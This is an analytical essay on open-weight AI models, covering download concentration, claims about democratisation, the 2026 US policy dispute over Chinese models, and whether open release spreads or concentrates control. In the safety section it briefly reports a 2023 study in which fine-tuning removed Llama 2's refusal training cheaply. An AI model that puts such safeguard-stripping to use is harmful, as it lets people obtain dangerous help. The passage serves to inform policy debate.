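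Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record, 凤凰网 reports. But no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded in Hugging Face's August analysis, according to The AI Wire. Downloads favour older models already built into software, whereas likes tend to go to new ones that people are curious about.

### Less concentration or a new leader

Use of models on Hugging Face as a whole is less concentrated among publishers than it was in 2021, but for language models the evidence points to a new leader with a very large share. Three firms with 20% each contribute 0.12 to the HHI, while a single firm with 46%, Qwen's share, contributes 0.21. Replacing three leaders with one can therefore increase concentration even if the new leader's share is smaller than their combined share.

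The earlier period probably had a single leader too. An HHI of 0.3 means the largest publisher has at least 30% of downloads. Encoders like BERT made up 76.8% of downloads of popular models in those years, so the leader was probably Google.

Qwen does not lead in every size class. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. Adding up each company's downloads within these lists gives the following shares.

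| Weights | Largest share of the top ten | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Alibaba, 62% | Google, 18% |
| 1–5 billion | Alibaba, 81% | Meta, 19% |
| 7–9 billion | Alibaba, 45% | Meta, 41% |
| 10–50 billion | Alibaba, 40% | OpenAI, 25% |
| 50–100 billion | Meta, 55% | Alibaba, 32% |
| 100–250 billion | OpenAI, 48% | Mistral, 27% |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek, 60% | Meta, 21% |

The shares would be lower if they included less popular models. For example, DeepSeek has 47% of all tracked downloads of models above 250 billion weights, not 60%. Each size is to some extent a separate market, because someone building a phone app can't use a model that needs a data centre. In most sizes, one company has around half of the downloads or more, and four different companies each lead in at least one size. A single figure for all language models would hide these differences, because it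 mostly reflects the small models that people download most.

The leading company has also changed quickly. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta led in the second half of 2024, and Qwen had 69% by February 2026. Because a company can lose its lead within a year, a large share gives it less power than it otherwise would. theCUBE Research expects Qwen's position to last longer, because its models come in so many sizes that developers can move from a laptop to a large hosted system without switching to another family. However, Llama also came in several sizes, and developers left it once better models were available.

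Alibaba's large share of downloads does not let it raise prices as a dominant seller could, because the weights are free and people who have them can keep using them. But Alibaba could stop publishing new models. Developers would then have to keep an ageing model or move to another family. Among models with 1 to 5 billion weights, the only other company in the top ten is Meta, whose entries there all date from 2024.

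## The argument that open release spreads capability

Supporters of open release often say that it democratises AI, a word with several meanings. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers in which researchers described their own work as democratising. The researchers did not explain how the work would democratise anything in 59% of the papers, and did not state a purpose in 75%. Those who stated one mostly wanted more people to get and use the technology, especially people without expertise.

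### Four meanings of democratising AI

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of its title phrase. The last column of the table shows how each applies to open-weight models.

| What becomes more democratic | Meaning | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Helps people who can run a model, and others through hosts and products |
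| Development | More people can build and adapt AI | Helps directly, since most licences let anyone change the model |
| Profits | More people share the income from AI | Helps some downstream developers, but gives nobody a share of the maker's income |
| Governance | More people have a say in decisions about AI | Does little, and can put some decisions beyond the public's reach |

Publishing a model's weights helps developers most. It helps users less, because someone who can't program gets more from a free chat app than from a 1.5-terabyte file. Profits go to whoever manages to sell something built on the model, and a government that wanted to spread them more evenly could tax open and closed companies alike.

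Of the four aims, governance is the hardest to serve by releasing weights. People who hold the weights can each decide what their own copy does, but Meta alone decided to close Muse Spark in April 2026 and to open a version of it in October. A release can also conflict with public control, because a parliament cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies, even if voters want it to. Seger and colleagues therefore warn against equating democratisation with accessibility, and give governance the main role in settling conflicts between the other aims.

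A company can also involve the public without publishing weights. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives two early examples, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. In the second, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a version of Claude, a closed model.

### The premises and their objections

The argument that openness spreads AI capability is mainly about the use and development of AI. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies, makes most of this argument. The steps of the argument are as follows.

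1. Publishing a model's weights lowers the cost of building with a capable model.
2. People outside the largest companies take advantage of this.
3. People who hold the weights depend less on any one supplier.
4. Free models limit what the makers of closed models can charge.
5. Therefore AI capability and its benefits spread to more people.

A start-up doesn't have to pay for a model's training, whether it downloads an open model such as Nemotron 3 Ultra or uses a closed one. With a closed model, it can open an account, spend a few dollars on tokens and launch a product the same week. For a company that needs only answers, open release mostly lowers the running costs. Generating a billion output tokens a month would cost $4,400 at the list price for GLM-5.2 and $50,000 for Claude Fable 5, although Fable is the better model and some products need it.

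The first premise is much stronger for people who want to change a model, such as the developers of the Welsh version of Nemotron or of Cursor's coding model. The largest models are an exception, because few outsiders have the hardware to fine-tune or even run them.

Plenty of evidence supports the second premise, since most of the developers SlashData surveyed and most of the research papers Dunivin counted in 2026 used open models. A sceptic could answer that the people who benefit already have skills and machines. Open models are much harder for developers to deploy in some regions than in others, so open release might widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Hosts and companies like Unsloth reduce this problem by doing the difficult work for others. The premise seems right about developers and researchers, but there is less evidence about other people.

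Events in 2026 illustrated the third premise. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer, after a dispute over a security flaw. Nobody could have removed GLM-5.2 from the machines of people who had already downloaded it. Those users still depend on a supplier for the next model, and Meta and Alibaba have both kept some models closed that users might have expected to be open. But an ageing model that a company owns gives it months to test a replacement, which is much better than losing access overnight.

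The fourth premise has the weakest support. Makers of closed models mostly kept their list prices unchanged during 2025, and the cheaper options that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 could reflect competition between the two companies as well as pressure from free models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and an opponent of the letter, wrote that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. He evidently thinks that free models put some pressure on companies like his, but this does not show how much prices would rise without them.

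Even if all four premises are true, open release spreads only the capability that the best closed models had some months earlier. RedMonk thinks this lag matters little once a model is good enough for the job. It considers that AI became much more useful with the closed models of November 2025, and judges that open models reached that level between April and July 2026, depending on the standard. This argument is convincing for a firm that wants to translate manuals or sort invoices, but weak when the benefit depends on having a better model than an opponent, as it may for a trader or a company defending itself against hackers.

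The conclusion about benefits in general also goes beyond the premises. The letter's signatories claim that competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Lower prices pass some of the gains to customers, but the premises don't establish who earns the profits from chips, hosting and products. They therefore support wider use and development much better than a wider sharing of profits.

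### What competition agencies concluded

Government agencies accepted parts of this argument in 2024. In July, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, wrote in a blog post called "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" that they expected open-weight models to encourage innovation, lower costs and give consumers more choice. A year earlier, FTC staff had warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company attracts customers and developers with an open product and closes it once they depend on it.

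The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, reported later that month. It found that open weights bring smaller organisations into AI development and take some market control away from a few large developers. It also considered their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but it could not rule them out for later models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against set thresholds and be ready to act.

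Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wanted customers to have a lasting choice of open and closed models. By April 2024, it had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA's greater concern was that such companies could restrict access to computing and data or use their existing products to steer customers towards their own AI, two problems that open weights do little to solve.

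When these agencies wrote, the best-known open-weight models came from Meta and Mistral. The leading ones are now mostly Chinese, so an American policy that encourages open models also helps Chinese companies. Open models have come closer to closed ones, which strengthens the competition argument for them but makes the NTIA's question about risk more urgent. The FTC's warning now looks perceptive, because Meta attracted developers with Llama and then kept Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot gave K3 a stricter licence than K2. However, neither company has locked anyone into a model they had already downloaded.

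The agencies' circumstances have changed too. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which the NTIA had written its report, and the British government replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive as part of a push for economic growth. In October, *Wired* reported that the FTC had taken down its post on open weights. The removal did not signal hostility to open models, since the White House's AI plan had endorsed them three months earlier.

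### The objection from safety

Someone can accept the whole argument and still oppose some releases. Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. In the same post, Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It objects that a capability that spreads to hospitals and start-ups also spreads to people who want to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

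The maker of a closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because its maker trained it to, but fine-tuning can undo that training. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Llama 2 with low-rank adaptation, on one graphics chip for less than $200. The largest version they altered, with 70 billion weights, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

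The letter's signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that criminals can also break into or misuse closed models, and that more people can find and fix flaws in an open model. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against an attacker supports the point about defenders. But Hugging Face needed an open model only because the filters on closed ones were too strict, and a company with a closed model could solve that by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version.

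Amodei doubts that equal access generally favours defenders. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. RedMonk notes that some observers find such fears overstated, because making a biological weapon poses many practical obstacles that writing malicious software does not.

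The risk of open release therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders can act. Open models lag behind closed ones by roughly four to seven months at hacking. If companies with closed models share new ones with defenders first, they can use those months to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have an equally capable open model. A few months would not be enough, however, to vaccinate a population. Open release may therefore be tolerable for some dangerous abilities but not others, which is a reason to judge models by what they can do and not by their licence alone.

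Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. The same rule would apply to both kinds, but it would probably be harder for makers of open models to meet. If testers find a problem, the maker of a closed model can often add a filter and release it anyway, while an open model has to be safe without one. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on modular training methods that might make it easier to build such open models.

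Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain from rules that delayed its free competitors. That interest is a reason to check its claims carefully with independent tests. Nvidia has an equally obvious interest in the opposite conclusion. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced tools.

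### The dispute of July and August 2026

American officials had considered restricting Chinese open models well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, cutting off American access to their models without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The other two were an official warning about Chinese laboratories and a set of supply-chain rules. Officials who feared harming innovation stopped all four. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration also held back from adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List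 to avoid friction with Beijing, although a government panel had approved the move.

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. On 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day, Axios reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. An unnamed source close to the administration said leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese models.

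On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot on 22 July of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3.

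The administration did not attack openness itself. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defends ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation and condemns only large-scale, covert distillation. On 23 July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly reported that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models. They published this while the weights were still private, when a bad result could have made a difference.

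The open letter appeared on Friday 24 July with 25 signatories, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI signed within hours and was among the 32 signatories that Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) had counted by the early morning of 25 July in California. Google joined that weekend. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 had signed.

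The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories do not mention China or Moonshot, and that wider use of open models could increase chip sales. The August version of the letter also lists AMD, Intel, Amazon and many hosting companies, all of which earn money when people run free models. OpenAI and Google have less to gain, but signing committed them to very little. They did not promise to publish anything, and the letter leaves room for legal action against unlawful distillation of closed models.

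Anthropic was now the only leading American laboratory that had not signed. It published Amodei's response on 27 July, the deadline for releasing K3's weights, which Moonshot met. Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He also said banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Besides safety tests, he asked the government to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation.

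On 4 August, the White House showed companies its framework for testing advanced models, under which they can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies the same day that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Supporters of open models had won for the time being, but the government had not decided what to do about Chinese open models. Some experts thought the exemption could give Chinese companies an advantage, since many of the best open models are theirs.

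### Restrictions since August

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, by mid-October, the United States had not put the makers of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. Members of Congress were instead trying to keep the models out of government. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as derivatives made by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Neither bill was law then. Under such rules, an American start-up that had fine-tuned Qwen would keep its weights, which the supplier could not take back, but it could lose its government customers.

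China's government may also affect what its companies publish. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect the Qwen and DeepSeek models that people already use. But new models are not public until they are released. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing under the draft, which suggests that companies might still need approval for some future releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

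The strongest American measure so far is a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires licences when Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites a think tank's estimate that such rentals could have supplied about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. The rule is closer to what Amodei had asked for than to a ban on open models, but it could reduce the supply of new ones.

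Some effects were visible a week later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but one of the sources said American companies' defences against distillation had helped delay it and the new rule could postpone it into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

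## The argument that open release concentrates control

Critics of open release accept that many people can use a published model, but they ask who controls the resources needed to build and run the next one. They start from the kind of dependence seen at Moonshot and Z.ai. Both companies publish their weights, yet one American rule about renting chips may delay their next models by months.

Luitse and Denkena (2021) made an early version of the argument in *The great Transformer*. They traced how the transformer, which Google had published openly, started a race to build ever larger models. They argued that this race shifted power towards large technology companies because the field increasingly divided into those who had large-scale computing and those who didn't. Their main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI sold through a paid interface and licensed exclusively to Microsoft. The case shows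 that publishing a design can leave control with whoever has the computing power, but not what happens when a company also publishes the weights.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West took up that question in a 2024 *Nature* paper, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They grant that the most open systems let people inspect, reuse and extend AI. Their argument against expecting much more from openness is roughly as follows.

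1. Building and running strong models takes computing power, data, skilled labour and a way to reach customers.
2. A few firms hold most of these.
3. Publishing weights does not share them.
4. Outsiders' work on a published model or tool flows back to the company that published it.
5. Therefore openness can strengthen the firms that practise it.

Without the step about outsiders' work, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that open release leaves the power of large firms unchanged. Widder, Whittaker and West mostly defend this conclusion. They add that companies often use talk of openness in ways that worsen concentration, for example to lobby for exemptions from regulation.

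### What a leading model takes

High training costs support the critics' argument. Taboga cites Stanford AI Index estimates that computing cost $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the 2026 counterpart of a $170 million run in 2024 would cost almost $1 billion. They also found that staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the models they examined in detail, so even a laboratory with free chips would need a great deal of money.

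DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Its main training run cost $5.6 million, about a thirtieth of the estimate for Llama 3.1, and Taboga cites a figure of $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1. But the $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to servers worth well over $1 billion, which it needed for experiments and for serving customers. The low cost of the training run therefore doesn't show that a laboratory with little money could have done it. DeepSeek does show that a company not considered a technology giant could get close to the best models, which few people expected in 2023.

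Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers and found in 2025 that companies' share of the total performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. About three-quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity.

Spending plans also support this argument. In early 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, much of it for data centres. Amazon's plan works out to about $8 billion every two weeks, the size of a Chinese national AI fund that RedMonk lists among the ways the state supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

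Cloud companies make money by renting out their machines, including to OpenAI and Anthropic, so owning the machines is not quite the same as controlling who builds models. Ownership gives a company more power when chips are scarce, or when it also sells a model that competes with its customer's.

Data are harder to rent. Taboga points out that Google has YouTube and its index of the web, that xAI has posts from the social network X, and that every company serving a model collects its customers' questions and corrections. Publishing a model's weights does not share any of this data. It can also reduce the data the publisher collects. When a hospital runs Qwen on its own machines, for example, Alibaba does not see the conversations.

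Taboga also lists what a paid product needs besides the weights. A coding assistant needs software that calls the model repeatedly and recovers from failures, tools such as a web browser, current information for the model to use, machines that can run it quickly, and a company that customers can hold to a contract. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. After it published the weights, other hosts could serve the customers it had turned away, but only if they had enough chips.

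The claims about scarce inputs are largely accurate, though "a few firms" understates the number for some of them. Perhaps a dozen companies can now train a model nearly as good as the best, but far fewer own the data centres.

### Nvidia's CUDA and Meta's PyTorch

An open model can still depend on closed software. Programs run on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of programming tools and ready-made calculations that Nvidia has built up since the 2000s. CUDA is free, but it works only with Nvidia's chips, and much of its code is secret. Its licence also forbids reverse-engineering programs compiled with it in order to run them on other companies' chips. None of this changed when Nvidia published Nemotron's weights and data.

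Most AI developers use a framework, which is software for building, training and running neural networks, instead of writing for CUDA directly. When a developer writes an instruction to multiply two tables of numbers, the framework passes it to CUDA if the machine has an Nvidia chip, or to different software if it has an AMD chip. In principle, the developer can change chips without rewriting the model, but somebody first has to connect the framework to each kind of chip and make it run fast there.

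The leading framework is PyTorch, which Meta's engineers created and released under a permissive licence. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) cites a count in which almost 70% of machine-learning papers with published code used it. Anyone could copy and change PyTorch, but until 2022 only Meta employees could approve changes to the official version, because Meta ran its own products on the same code.

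Meta's control of PyTorch could discourage other companies from contributing to it. Suppose AMD spends a year connecting PyTorch to its chips, and Meta then drops support for them. AMD's work would lose most of its value. Economists call this hold-up, and companies that fear it invest less. A company that builds an app with PyTorch has less to fear, because it uses the same commands as everyone else and Meta is unlikely to break them.

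In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's first board included AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), board members influence PyTorch's direction through their votes. The transfer changed who controlled the software, but the licence stayed the same, so the same people could still use it.

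Yue and Nagle used the move to measure how much control matters. They collected the changes that 4,138 people made to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023, and identified many of these people's employers from email addresses and public profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta had privately told some companies about its plans. The table shows the percentage of each group who contributed code in an average month, calculated from the study's regression results.

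| Contributors | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The contribution rate of chip makers' employees doubled. Yue and Nagle describe the increase as 47%, but they appear to have divided by the later rate instead of the earlier one. Other outside companies, such as app developers and cloud providers, did not contribute more. This is what one would expect if chip makers had been holding back for fear of Meta. Nvidia was the one chip maker that did not increase its contributions, which had been heavy for years. It probably had little to fear, because Meta depended on its chips.

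ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and could have made every chip maker more interested in AI software. Yue and Nagle checked this by looking at TensorFlow, Google's competing framework, which had no change of control. Chip makers did not increase their contributions to TensorFlow relative to other companies. Another possible cause is PyTorch 2.0, announced in December 2022, which made it easier to support new chips by reducing more than 2,000 basic operations to about 250. But chip makers' contributions to PyTorch had already risen by then, so the new version cannot be the whole explanation.

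The total gain for PyTorch was small. Meta's contributions rose during the transition and then fell back, and many of its most experienced contributors left the project just before the announcement. Yue and Nagle argue that sharing control moves the incentive to invest from one company to others, so total work on a project can fall if the original company did most of it. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, but this conclusion is much less favorable than the publicity around the move.

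PyTorch supports the critics' argument in one respect. Although its licence was open, Meta kept enough control to discourage other companies from investing, and this changed only when Meta gave up some of that control. Even then, as of July 2024, only Meta employees could formally merge changes into the code. Meta and Alibaba have shared less control over their models, since each decides alone what the next version of Muse or Qwen will be and whether to publish it.

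### How much outside work returns to the publisher

Companies that publish software hope others will help develop it. When Google released TensorFlow in 2015, Google engineer Jeff Dean said he hoped the community would adopt and improve it, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024).

Meta received some free work on PyTorch, but the amount was limited. From PyTorch's start to 2024, Meta's employees made 71% of the changes, other companies' employees 18%, and everyone else 11%. The number of changes is a poor measure of their value, and the outside share includes work that Meta would never have paid for. Almost all of Google's contributions were to make PyTorch run on Google's own chips. Meta may still gain from that indirectly, because a large buyer of chips pays less when more suppliers can compete for its business.

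A company gains less from outside work on its open models than from outside work on its open-source software. An engineer at Meta can add an outsider's correction to PyTorch and keep everything else. Nobody can combine the 58,000 derivatives of Meta's models into a better Llama in the same way, because developers changed the weights for different purposes, and one developer's changes may undo another's. Meta can still learn from the methods those developers used, and from tools such as llama.cpp, but so can Google and DeepSeek. Outside work can concentrate control only if the company that published the model gains more from that work than its competitors do.

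Download history does not suggest that open release usually concentrates control. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost most of their early share on Hugging Face, and Longpre and colleagues found that developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half, even when they credited each download to the original model's maker. Image generators account for much of that change. But if publishing a popular model reliably strengthened its maker, Meta would have found it much easier to keep the lead Llama gave it.

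Taboga offers a better account of who gains, based on free software since the 1990s. Amazon built a large business by renting out databases that other people had written and given away. Microsoft fought the free operating system Linux and later sold it on its own cloud. In both cases, the company that gained owned something scarce that people needed alongside the free product, and it did not need to have released that product itself. By this reasoning, Nvidia and Amazon can gain even when Moonshot publishes the model.

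Open release can strengthen companies that are already powerful, mainly because they own the chips, clouds and customer relationships. The work that outsiders do for free matters much less. Even so, publishing weights is unlikely to break up the industry.

### Free models and predatory pricing

A rich company can also hurt independent model makers by giving away something close to what they sell, since they may have no other income. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, on the economics of open models: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

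Some independent companies have stopped competing to build their own general models. Character.AI, co-founded by Noam Shazeer, stopped training its own large models after Google rehired him, and adapted open ones instead. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known model maker, shifted in 2024 from building general models to helping clients use AI. Free models made both decisions easier, but training costs and competition from closed models also contributed. Character.AI also saved money, since it no longer had to pay for the most expensive part of its product.

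Selling below cost to drive out competitors, known as predatory pricing, can be illegal. Under a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff must show that the price is below a suitable measure of the seller's costs and that the seller has a realistic chance of recovering its losses later, normally by raising prices once the competitors have gone. European courts are stricter with dominant companies. They presume that a price below average variable cost (the cost that rises with each unit sold) is an abuse, and they do not require proof that the company could recover its losses.

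Both tests are hard to apply to a file that people can copy. A price of zero is far below a model's average cost if training is included, but each additional download costs almost nothing. If Meta spent $500 million on a model for WhatsApp and another $5 million preparing it for release, a court would have to decide which figure to use.

Daniel Wallace, who wanted to sell a competing operating system, sued IBM and two other companies, claiming that they were using Linux's licence to fix its price at zero. An American appeals court rejected the claim in 2006. It reasoned that predatory pricing harms customers only if the price later rises, and that the licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version of Linux to let others use it for free.

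This reasoning applies well to weights already public under a permissive licence, since a company that tried to charge for them would be competing with free copies, but less well to the company's next model. Linux's licence covers later versions built from the same code, whereas Apache 2.0 allows a company to publish one model, wait for its competitors to give up, and sell a closed successor. The plan would work only if competitors stayed away. A closed American laboratory or a new Chinese one could enter the market at any time, so the company might never recover its money.

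In 2012 a commercial court in Paris ordered Google to pay €500,000 to Bottin Cartographes, a map company, for offering Google's online maps to businesses for free. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. The claim was more plausible against Google, which was dominant in search, than a similar one would be against Meta, whose open models were behind several Chinese ones in 2026.

Chinese companies face a related accusation of dumping, which in trade law usually means exporting a product for less than its domestic price. In RedMonk's view, this definition fits open models no better than it fits open-source software. Open Qwen models, for example, are free in China as well as abroad. Subsidies are a more reasonable complaint, though it is hard to tell how much of a model's low price comes from public money rather than good engineering.

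The legal comparison therefore doesn't fit most releases, but the legal test is narrower than the critics' concern about concentration. A free model can be legal and good for its users, and still leave fewer independent companies able to train the next one. The Open Source Initiative raises this problem when it warns that the makers of widely used open models may have fewer resources to maintain them.

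### When a company stops publishing

A company that publishes weights can stop at any time, as Meta did for several months in 2026. Its users keep the models they have but do not get the next version.

That loss grows with time. In Mozilla's data, the length of the tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued, a model that matched them when its maker stopped publishing could, a year later, handle tasks only about 22% as long as the best closed models could by then. A company selling a coding assistant built on that model would have to replace the model within months.

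Outsiders can keep an abandoned model useful for a while. They can fine-tune it, connect it to a search engine to give it current information, and fix the software that runs it. Free software can be kept useful for longer. When Oracle was about to take over the database MySQL, one of MySQL's creators copied the code and continued it as MariaDB, which companies still use. A few dozen programmers can keep a project like that going for years. Someone who wanted to continue Llama without Meta could start from the old weights, but would eventually have to pay for another large training run.

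Developers who use an open model depend on its publisher less than users of a closed model do, but more than users of ordinary free software do. The more companies publish good models, the less developers depend on any one of them. Developers who left Llama could move to Qwen, but they would have a much harder time if Alibaba and DeepSeek both stopped releasing models. The proposed Chinese export controls and the American limits on chip rental make that somewhat more likely, because one government's decision could affect several publishers at once.

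### Closed release or public provision

Supporters of open release answer that closed models need the same scarce inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the same chips and cloud services as Moonshot, and their customers also depend on the two companies themselves. If Meta had kept every Llama model private, it would have had just as many data centres, but fewer people could have built on its work. The scarcity of computing power, data and labour is a reason to worry about the whole industry, but it does not show that open release is worse than closed release.

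The clearest difference under open release is that competing hosts can sell access to a model, so its maker is not the only seller. This competition does not extend to every layer of the supply chain, because many hosts rely on Nvidia's chips and some rent them from the large cloud companies.

The risk that a model will suddenly be withdrawn is another argument for openness. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 as proof that the American government had found a "kill switch". The institute, which opposes restrictions on open models, thinks the episode helped Chinese developers.

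Even some of the critics' allies accept this comparison. A publication of the AI Now Institute, which West was helping to lead when the *Nature* paper appeared, mentions companies' wish to capture developers' attention as a common criticism of open source. But it also says that openness is an effective way to give many more people access to important technology than closed models do.

Open release looks much weaker than public provision, in which a government or university pays for the computing and makes the model available to everyone. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) studies a smaller precedent, scikit-learn, a widely used free collection of machine-learning tools. Its community of developers runs the project with public and private funding, and no technology company controls it. Unlike scikit-learn, which mostly needs programmers' time, a public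 language model needs a data centre.

Switzerland has shown with Apertus that this is possible up to a point. The consortium trained the largest version on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips in a national supercomputer. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, almost as many as Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. But Apertus is far behind the best models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a closed model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly eighty times as many as Apertus.

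The right comparison depends on the decision. A government considering whether to restrict open models should compare them with closed ones, because a restriction would not create any public computing. On concentration alone, that comparison favours open models. A government deciding whether to pay for computing, or to act against a dominant chip or cloud company, should not treat free weights as a substitute for either. Widder, Whittaker and West are right on this point, because published models do not give a university the machines to train its own.

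The two approaches also help each other. Public laboratories save money by using methods and data that companies have published. The German–English model, for example, took an eighth of its training mix from Nvidia. This leaves public laboratories partly dependent on companies that may stop publishing. To become less dependent, a public laboratory would need its own data and staff, and enough money to train a new model every year or so.
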